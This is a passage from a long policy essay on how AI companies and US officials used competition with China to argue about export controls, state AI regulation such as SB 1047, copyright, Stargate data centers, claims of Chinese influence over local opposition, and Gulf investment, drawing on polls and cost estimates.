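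The American lead could grow if American labs sped up or if export controls slowed Chinese labs. Amodei saw that only the controls would give the Americans more time before Chinese labs caught up. Suppose that American labs would reach some dangerous capability at the start of 2027 and Chinese labs two years later. The Americans would then have until the start of 2029 to make it safe without losing their lead. If they reached it a year earlier, the lead would grow to three years, but the deadline would still be 2029. If export controls delayed the Chinese labs by a year instead, the deadline would move to 2030.

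If American labs speed up, they spend more of their time studying the dangerous system and less preparing for it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in models with near-human abilities, so this shift could be worthwhile. But if Chinese labs can copy American advances, speeding up also helps them build such a system sooner, which leaves the Americans less time in total. Amodei accepted that some acceleration would be necessary and would leave less time to be careful.

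He expected some chips to get past the controls. He thought DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, some of them probably smuggled, but that a million would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to get. China might match American chips in 10 to 15 years, but he thought that would be too late to matter, because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The policy also suited Anthropic, since it would hold back a competitor and Anthropic had no chip sales to lose.

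Amodei was more skeptical about cooperation with China. He understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with their Chinese counterparts and had found little interest. He thought agreements were still worth having because they might make things 10 percent safer. But he believed that only compelling evidence that AI threatened both countries could get them to stop, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their first task. In the ChinaTalk interview, he thus named a condition under which he would reconsider, which Altman and Aschenbrenner did not.

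### Whether the later statements break the pledges

Altman could call for an American lead in 2024 without breaking OpenAI's charter. The charter's promise to assist a competitor covered only value-aligned projects, and hardly anyone at OpenAI would have put a Chinese state project in that category. But the promise came from a worry that a race would leave too little time for safety, and OpenAI did not limit that worry to races between friendly labs. A race with China leaves as little time as a race with Google. It may leave less, since Congress could slow Google and OpenAI down together but could not slow a Chinese project.

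The promise should have been easiest to keep with another American lab, but it has never led OpenAI to stop competing with one. Anthropic was the obvious candidate, since safety was its stated reason for existing. Anyone at OpenAI who believed the dates Amodei gave in early 2025 had to consider whether Anthropic was within two years of AGI. OpenAI could reply that it expected to get there first. Any lab in a close race can say the same, so the clause has no effect when two labs are level, which is when Amodei himself says racing is most dangerous.

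Anthropic's case is harder to judge because its early commitments were vaguer. It could keep its capabilities research unpublished either to avoid a race or to preserve a democratic lead, since secrecy slows American and Chinese competitors alike. Export controls are also consistent with its early statements. The entente strategy is hard to reconcile with them because its first step is for democracies to build more powerful models quickly. Anthropic also cannot say that it had worried only about races between companies, because in 2023 it warned of competition that might lead "corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems".

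Competition with China does not explain why Anthropic moved to the front of the field. The models it had to beat when it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 were American, and by the company's own account Opus beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks. Ten months later Amodei described DeepSeek's release as the first time a Chinese company had produced a strong model, though Anthropic had been watching DeepSeek for over a year by then and may have expected it.

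Amodei has a different defense, that he never changed his mind. He told ChinaTalk that he had felt for a long time that the United States must stay ahead of China, and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". It was not quite the first time, since he had published the entente strategy a few months before. If he already held this view in 2022, when he said that Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead, he did not reverse himself, but the employees and investors who joined Anthropic because of its caution did so without knowing he held it.

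## 2024–2026: China as an argument against regulation and copyright limits

In the summer of 2024, Sam Altman called in the Washington Post for democracies to lead China in AI, and much of the technology industry cited competition with China as a reason to oppose SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Transformer, the bill was the first American proposal to make AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them.

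### The campaign against SB 1047

The bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, listed its requirements in a hostile letter to Wiener. Developers would have had to secure their models against intruders, write a safety protocol with detailed tests, review it every year, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. They would also have had to describe, under penalty of perjury, the serious harm a model might cause. The penalty could be 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the bill a light touch.

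The firm told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models" and that this was therefore the worst time for new burdens. It also launched a website to warn Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Several prominent researchers also opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li, who had announced Google's AI center in Beijing seven years earlier.

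Chinese labs were catching up, but that did not mean the bill would help them. The firm linked the two by arguing that developers might leave California for other states or countries, including China. But a lab could move to Texas and still be American, while moving to China would subject it to Chinese rules. The firm's better objections didn't involve China. Startups cannot afford the lawyers that large companies employ, and the firm read the bill as covering anyone who modified a large model, however cheaply.

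OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill in a letter on August 21. It supported the aim of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate, arguing that a federal framework would help the country "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, though the letter did object to California agencies overseeing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It did not object to the tests themselves. Its point about China was a reason to prefer federal rules to state rules, not a reason to have fewer rules.

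OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, according to The Nation (2024), though companies don't always share their trade group's position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), replied in March with 15 pages of proposals. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in them, including at least one in every proposal.

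| Request | Claim about China | What OpenAI stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws for companies in a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their laws more easily against American firms than Chinese ones | Fewer obligations and less liability |
| Fair use of copyrighted text for training | Chinese labs will use the same data whatever the law says | Training data without license fees |
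| Looser export rules for friendly countries, strict ones for China | China will coerce countries that need AI into adopting its systems | More foreign customers |
| Faster adoption of AI by the government | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and army | Federal contracts |
| Help with building data centers | Money that America fails to attract will go to Chinese-backed projects | Cheaper, quicker construction |

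Altman had proposed a licensing agency in 2023. Lehane instead wanted a partnership that companies could join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", with those that joined protected from state rules on frontier models. He cited 781 AI bills in state legislatures, but most bills never become law, and SB 1047, the one he named, had already been vetoed. California can, however, enforce its laws more easily against OpenAI than against DeepSeek, which would matter a great deal if a state law delayed training but very little if it required a lab to publish its safety plan.

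The most dramatic claim was about copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had "unfettered access to data" and American companies had no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is true only if Chinese labs train on copyrighted works regardless, American labs cannot, and the difference in data is large enough to decide the race. The first condition is likely. But American labs could license the works, and more than 400 Hollywood figures urged AI companies to negotiate licenses, as other industries do. Lehane also did not say how much worse a model would be without the disputed works.

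Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if OpenAI had to pay for data. The objection is sound, although Platformer's author co-hosts a podcast for the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI. A better argument for fair use, and one that doesn't depend on China, is that no lab could find and pay the owners of millions of web pages.

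Lehane was more convincing about government adoption, because he quantified the delay. He wrote that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, with no clear evidence that the extra time protected anything. The government gets little from the country's lead in AI if it cannot use the best American models. But the delay would be worth fixing even without competition from China.

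Parts of the export proposal read like a sales plan. Lehane defined the "Total Addressable Market" for American AI as the whole world except China and its few allies. He wanted to lift the caps on how much compute friendly countries could buy, keep chips out of China, and coordinate bans on Huawei's chips. The claim about China does support this request, since a country that can't buy American systems may well buy Chinese ones.

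### DeepSeek as a reason for old requests

Platformer also observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 confirms this for state laws, since it came five months before R1. Lehane wrote that his proposals came from a blueprint OpenAI had already published, with updates only on copyright. He presented R1 as a sign that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". That could strengthen the case for the existing proposals, but R1 hardly changed what OpenAI wanted, except on copyright.

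Meta's main concern was its freedom to publish open-weight models. It argued that export controls on them would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention the researchers who had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted works was fair use.

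Abiri quotes Google describing a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models and argued that developers should not be responsible for what their customers do with a model. A law that made Google pay for a disaster would cost it money afterward, but it is less obvious how the law would help China before then.

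Anthropic cited DeepSeek's R1 in asking for more government scrutiny of AI models. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious, and concluded that the government should be able to quickly test powerful foreign and domestic models, including Anthropic's own. Platformer, whose author has a partner at Anthropic, described the company as presenting its safety concerns as matters of national security to get them past the administration. Anthropic also made requests more like its competitors', urging the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" and warning that a shortage of energy could force American developers overseas.

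### The fight over state laws

At the May 2025 Senate hearing, Altman also complained that it was hard to work out "how to comply with 50 different sets of regulations" (Poynter, 2025). Two weeks later the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. A state that passed an AI law would lose access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues).

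Senator Ted Cruz said on CNBC that a patchwork of state laws would drive AI development abroad and "cause America to lose the AI race to China". His Senate Commerce Committee made the same case in a fact sheet, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, which said no single state should set the rules for the whole country. The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the bill.

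The industry then spent much more on opposing regulation. One of its earlier, more modest efforts was a campaign by the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group. The group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on Facebook ads against AI regulation between February and June of one year, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. The ads argued that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States.

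In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political groups. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). A month later Meta put "tens of millions" into its own political group to fight state bills that it thought would hurt the US in the race with China, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest ‘Tens of Millions’ to Combat State-Level AI Bills*.

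By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that the network's main group raised in the first quarter. The public can trace only part of the total. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, counts $80.8 million in reported receipts for the network's political committees. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs issue ads and doesn't have to name its donors.

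State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that again focused on overriding state laws. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill to require safety reports from AI labs. That bill was milder than SB 1047, so supporting it did not contradict OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. But it shows that OpenAI could accept some state rules on frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that state rules in themselves would let China win the AI race. Brockman was still among the main donors to a network that opposed such rules.

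### What safety rules would cost

In 2025, Scott Alexander did some arithmetic in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, to help assess whether such rules would lose America its lead. He looked at California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and tell the government if the models could.

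Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a lab to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People at the labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the figure to around 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the demands he expected next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

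Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a drop from a tenfold to a 9.8-fold advantage shortens that lead by 0.9 percent, or three to six days.

His estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run. For a model that cost just over SB 1047's $100 million threshold, $25 million of testing would add about a quarter to the cost. A smaller developer would presumably test less, but the potential added cost helps explain why startup investors fought the bill so hard.

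A more serious objection is that some rules delay labs rather than cost them money. If a regulator held every new model for a month, a lab would lose a month of use however many chips it had. Its research might lose less time, since it could train the next model while it waited, but the loss could still be several times Alexander's total.

Alexander also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules accumulate. That would roughly double the cost of training and cut the compute advantage to fivefold, which on the same scale is worth about four to seven months. This would be a serious loss, since Parrack estimates the American lead in research at only a few months. The China argument could therefore be a reason to oppose very heavy regulation, but not the bills that companies were actually fighting.

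Alexander makes an exception for laws about how people use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would require schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess every year whether it discriminates, and to let the people affected appeal. Such a law would barely affect a lab with a $25 billion training budget, but a small business might give up on AI. Alexander thinks China's best chance of winning is to apply AI faster, so he takes that risk seriously.

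For comparison, he cites an estimate that letting Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China would reduce the American advantage in new compute from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. Even if the advantage starts at 10 times, that would shorten the American lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation because of the race with China while he worked to loosen the chip controls. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. He may be right, but someone willing to risk a year of the lead on that theory can't easily object to a rule that would shorten it by a week.

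Some safety rules might even widen the US lead over China. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and safety advocates want location checks on chips, which would make the chips harder to smuggle into China.

### One regulator or fifty

Abiri calls trading oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down substantially, and racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

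For the second, he uses examples from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorization by 40 percent, and companies that finished the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration more money and set deadlines.

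These examples are weaker evidence than Abiri suggests. The companies that completed the British program may have been better to begin with. The drug reviews became faster than earlier reviews, but that doesn't make them faster than no review. The examples do show that a rule's design can greatly affect its cost, and Abiri accepts that bad design is expensive. The Dodd-Frank banking law raised costs in its industry by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

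His evidence from China is more directly relevant. Since 2023 China has required security assessments before companies release generative AI to the public. Baidu's Ernie Bot waited about six months for approval, though most leading Chinese models later got through in weeks. China therefore does regulate AI, contrary to American lobbyists' warnings that it will race ahead without rules. But Beijing has trimmed its rules to help its companies, so it is under the same pressure.

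Abiri and Alexander both think the United States can adopt moderate safety rules without losing much ground to China, but for different reasons. Alexander expects the tenfold American advantage in compute to protect the country's lead. Abiri cites the same advantage but says Chinese models have nearly caught up despite it. If Abiri is right, a small loss of compute matters less than Alexander thinks, but the American lead is also smaller.

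The best reply to Abiri is that AI companies could face fifty different sets of state rules. In his examples from finance and medicine, companies deal with a single national regulator that follows a predictable procedure. AI companies would not have that predictability if every state defined a dangerous model differently or set its own deadline for reporting an accident. Abiri also credits California's zero-emission mandate for cars with setting off the electric vehicle revolution, but the success of one state's rule doesn't show that fifty different rules can work. Large labs can pay lawyers to handle the differences, but small firms often can't, a problem that would exist even without competition from China.

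The objection to a patchwork of state laws is also an argument for a federal law, since one demanding national standard would end the patchwork just as a moratorium would. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended the state laws without putting a federal standard in their place, and Lehane's alternative to them was voluntary. Inconsistency among state laws isn't enough to justify either proposal. Supporters also have to show that the rules themselves would slow American labs enough to help China, and the available estimates don't support that for laws like SB 53.

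### Whether China changes voters' minds

The closest thing to a test of the argument's effect on the public is *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), a poll of 2,000 registered voters that Newt Gingrich's company helped America's New Majority Project run. At first, 19 percent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible and 66 percent wanted limits. The pollsters then asked whether Chinese leadership in AI was a greater danger than rapid American development, and whether people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement. When they repeated the original question, support for speed had risen to 33 percent and support for limits had fallen to 50 percent.

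The 14-point shift is large, but the poll probably overstates it. The same people answered the same question twice within minutes, and the questions in between made clear which considerations the pollsters had in mind. No control group answered questions about something else. Even after the shift, limits remained the more popular choice by 17 points.

In other polls that posed the tradeoff directly, respondents favored safety. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. TIME reported on a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which favors a more cautious path. In that poll, 50 percent wanted to use the American lead to enforce safety restrictions on powerful AI everywhere, while 23 percent wanted to build it as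 fast as possible to outpace China. The wording favored the cautious option, which also promised to stop other countries from building dangerous systems.

When pollsters leave China out, the result is more lopsided. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 80 percent of adults would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. The questions differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference between this poll and the others to the mention of China.

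*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland, 2025) reports a survey that gave 1,202 adults the best arguments for and against regulation. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Afterwards, 79 percent still wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use.

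A proper test would show a message about China to a random half of the respondents and then ask everyone about regulation. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an older experiment of this kind on military spending. Most of its messages about an arms race with China barely changed respondents' preferences, and the one exception made them less willing to invest in military AI.

Many Americans care whether their country leads in AI, but they don't seem to conclude that the states should stop regulating it. In June 2026, 43 percent told the Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* survey of 1,007 likely voters that month, only 16 percent, and only 20 percent of Republicans, would have barred states from regulating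 AI.

The industry's warnings have probably reached some voters. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement, but 74 percent of voters in the 2024 poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep one.

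## 2025–2026: Stargate and data centers as national security

AI companies also cited competition with China when they wanted help building data centers. On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate, a new company that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate's first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX.

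OpenAI and SoftBank promised to start deploying $100 billion "immediately". They said Stargate would "secure American leadership in AI" and provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". They didn't mention China or explain what the capability was, but others soon linked the project to China. THE Journal's *Tech Giants Launch $100 Billion National AI Infrastructure Project* (2025) cited an estimate that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects and could go to China-backed ones if America failed to attract it. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported a September speech by Senator Ted Cruz at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, where his "message number one" was that America would beat China in the race for AI.

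### What the partners have built

A year after the announcement, the joint company had reportedly hired nobody and was not developing any data centers. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* attributes this to the partners' arguments over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not back a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Stargate is now a name for sites, including one in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI uses hardware owned by other companies.

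The research group Epoch AI tracks the construction through satellite images and permits. In April 2026 it counted seven American sites with a planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts (GW), close to New York City's peak demand (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). In August OpenAI signed a lease for a much larger site in Pike County, Ohio.

| Site | Planned power | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings in use by September 2026, the rest nearly complete |
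| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction, first chips due around the end of 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction, completion expected in late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction, nothing running in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in early 2026, completion expected in late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in early 2026, completion expected in late 2028 |
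| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared in early 2026, no completion date |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW for computing equipment alone | First 0.8 GW due in 2028, the rest by 2032 |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion. That is about 6 percent of the $500 billion promised over four years, nearly half of which have passed. The partners have also spent money at the other sites, so the true share is higher. But they hardly spent the promised $100 billion immediately, since the buildings running at Abilene at the end of 2025 had cost about $7.8 billion.

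OpenAI prefers to count the capacity it has "secured", which includes sites where nothing has been built yet. By that measure, it had passed its 2029 goal of 10 GW by April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). About 0.6 GW was running at the time.

The project still depends on other companies' credit. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own the Pike County campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the site, is guaranteeing part of the deal. If OpenAI drops the lease, and SB Energy can't find another tenant and has to sell at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, raised $20 billion in November 2026 (Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its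 OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It then announced that it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract, and dismissed in advance any press reports to the contrary.

### The electron gap

In a letter to the White House's science and technology office on October 27, 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that an electricity shortage threatened America's lead in AI, because China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW (Lehane, 2025). He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. *Seizing the AI opportunity*, OpenAI's post about the letter, called electrons "the new oil".

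Lehane wrote that China accounted for more than half of the world's growth in electricity and the United States for 12 percent, as OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) had done a month earlier. The 12 percent is wrong. If the 51 GW added by the United States were 12 percent of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425 GW, less than the 429 GW China added alone. Fifty-one is 12 percent of 429, so OpenAI probably divided the American figure by China's instead of the world's. On OpenAI's own figures, the American share was between 6 and 11 percent. The mistake makes the United States look better, so it didn't help OpenAI's case.

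The eightfold difference is a fair rough guide because both countries mostly added sources that on average produce well below their rated power, solar and wind in China and solar in the United States.

Lehane wanted faster environmental reviews and permits, quicker grid connections, and federal financing for transmission lines. He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of scarce parts such as transformers, to counter Chinese dominance of the materials. His request to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers would have helped OpenAI most directly. If the credit's 35 percent rate had applied to everything at Abilene, it would have been worth about $11 billion. Oracle and the site's other owners would have collected it, but their savings could have lowered OpenAI's rent.

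On November 5 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the borrowing behind AI infrastructure. Within hours she withdrew the word and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The White House's David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

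Lehane's letter is consistent with that denial, since he requested guarantees for manufacturers, not data centers. But it also shows that OpenAI wanted public money for data centers through a tax credit, which costs taxpayers money every time it is used, while a guarantee costs them money only if the borrower fails. Friar also seems to have been right that lenders wanted somebody to back the debt, and Nvidia agreed to do so in Ohio.

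### Whether electricity decides the race

By Parrack's estimate, the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, despite China's advantage in electricity. Chinese labs are short of advanced chips, and building more power plants won't fix that. American companies can buy the chips but have trouble finding sites with enough power to run them. The electron gap is therefore much better evidence of what limits American labs than of whether China is catching up. It would matter more if China obtained enough chips, because China could power them quickly and would have enough electricity to run less efficient ones.

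Even in the United States, the problem is often getting power to a particular place on time. The seven sites in Epoch's April survey would add demand over several years equal to about a sixth of the capacity the country added in 2024, although other companies are also building. At least three will burn natural gas on site, which costs more but avoids a long wait for a grid connection.

Data center projects do face delays. Lehane cited a transmission line in the Midwest that took 13 years to complete, and waits of more than two years for electrical equipment. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in 2026. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Shackelford County campus had a permit for less than half the power it needed until November of that year. Faster permits and grid connections would address these problems more directly than a national target.

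Compute is also the clearest advantage the United States has over China. Epoch estimates that the seven sites would hold the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025. If a lead in AI compounds, having that much compute a year earlier could matter a great deal.

However, five of the seven sites are not due for completion until late 2028, and construction in Pike County, Ohio, will continue until 2032. If Amodei is right that the critical period will come by 2030 at the latest, much of the Ohio campus will open after the lead matters most.

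OpenAI has not said how much of the capacity will train models and how much will serve customers. It trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and Oracle says a later model, Astra, was trained there too. For Pike County, OpenAI (2026) cited both frontier training and growing demand for its products. Serving customers can help training, since it brings in money for the next model and a company can move chips between the two tasks. Serving customers also counts toward the lead if the lead means worldwide adoption. But some uses, such as answering students' homework questions, have no obvious national security benefit. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the company can estimate how much a smaller buildout would slow OpenAI's research.

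Most of the buildout would probably happen without the national security argument. When OpenAI explained in April 2026 why it needed more sites, it said that "demand for AI is growing" and did not mention China. It had dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the 900-megawatt site next door. Nvidia would be unlikely to risk $105 billion on the campus in Ohio unless it expected commercial demand. The security argument is more likely to affect terms such as tax credits, faster permits and access to federal land, which makes up part of the Pike County site. Better terms could bring some capacity online months sooner.

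### Blaming China for local opposition

By 2026 local opposition had become a serious obstacle to building data centers. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley 2026) cites Heatmap polls in which registered voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center near them, but opposed it by 71 to 21 percent by May 2026. Officials of both parties have backed moratoriums. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to pause permits.

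Some supporters of data centers blamed China for opposition to the projects. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was not "organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found the idea spreading among wealthy technology investors, many of whom had money in AI. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality backing a 40,000-acre data center project in Utah, claimed to have found "two cells" working for the Chinese government. He named a political consultancy and a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and both denied it. The nonprofit's 2024 revenue was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reported that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit. He also agreed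 to cut the project to a quarter of its original size.

OpenAI had better evidence of Chinese activity. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described banned ChatGPT accounts that were probably run by a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans on X and posted comments and cartoons blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no response. OpenAI had an interest in exaggerating the campaign, so its conclusion that the campaign had little effect is credible. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a think-tank brief, went beyond OpenAI's evidence in saying the operators worked "on behalf of Beijing".

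*China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that in August X identified 200,000 accounts that it suspected of taking part in Chinese influence operations, but only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI companies that need data centers. Another analysis, by the security company Alethea, documented Russian, Chinese and Iranian posts about data centers. Richards found that nearly all of its examples were translations or reposts of American journalism and research, and Alethea told him it had not tried to measure the posts' impact. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) also describes a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh and with 44,000 followers, that attacked data centers, which is foreign influence of a sort but not evidence of Chinese involvement.

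The claim that China was driving opposition to data centers reached Washington anyway. In June, a House committee asked the FBI for a briefing, citing an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That figure covers all opposition, not just any caused by foreigners. Senator Tom Cotton requested a Justice Department investigation. *U.S. Public Opposes Data Center Construction, Is China to Blame Again?* (2026), in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, replied that the real cause was electricity prices. President Trump also said China was driving the anger. *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (2026), in The Star, reported that people living near an AI facility in Virginia disagreed and complained about noise, fumes and gas turbines.

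Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team hadn't "found much". He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had no need to make them. Masley acknowledges that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some American fringe groups, which have helped angry residents block data centers in one or two places. He still considers China's effect negligible. Masley does not oppose new construction, so he has little reason to defend the protesters.

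A successful Chinese campaign against data centers would be evidence that China wants to slow American AI, but it would not settle whether residents' complaints, such as higher electricity bills, were justified. ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope* suggests that developers pay communities much more. It calculates that doubling the $45 million school budget in DeForest, Wisconsin, would cost a data center there about 1.5 percent of its revenue. In Pike County, OpenAI and SB Energy have each pledged $40 million to the community, for a campus that will reportedly hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. OpenAI also expects the project to generate hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local taxes over its lifetime, and has promised to pay its own energy costs.

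## 2024–2026: Gulf money and Gulf data centers

OpenAI and its rivals needed more electricity and money than they could easily find at home, and the monarchies of the Persian Gulf had plenty of both. One defense of doing business with them is that the Gulf states will build on Chinese technology if American firms don't supply them, so a deal keeps a country out of China's sphere of influence. A second is that a lab needs the money to stay at the frontier.

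### Microsoft and G42

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is the strongest example for the first defense because it did use Chinese technology. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In January 2024 Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on an export blacklist. According to OODA Loop, he alleged that G42 had relationships with Chinese firms already on such lists, including Huawei.

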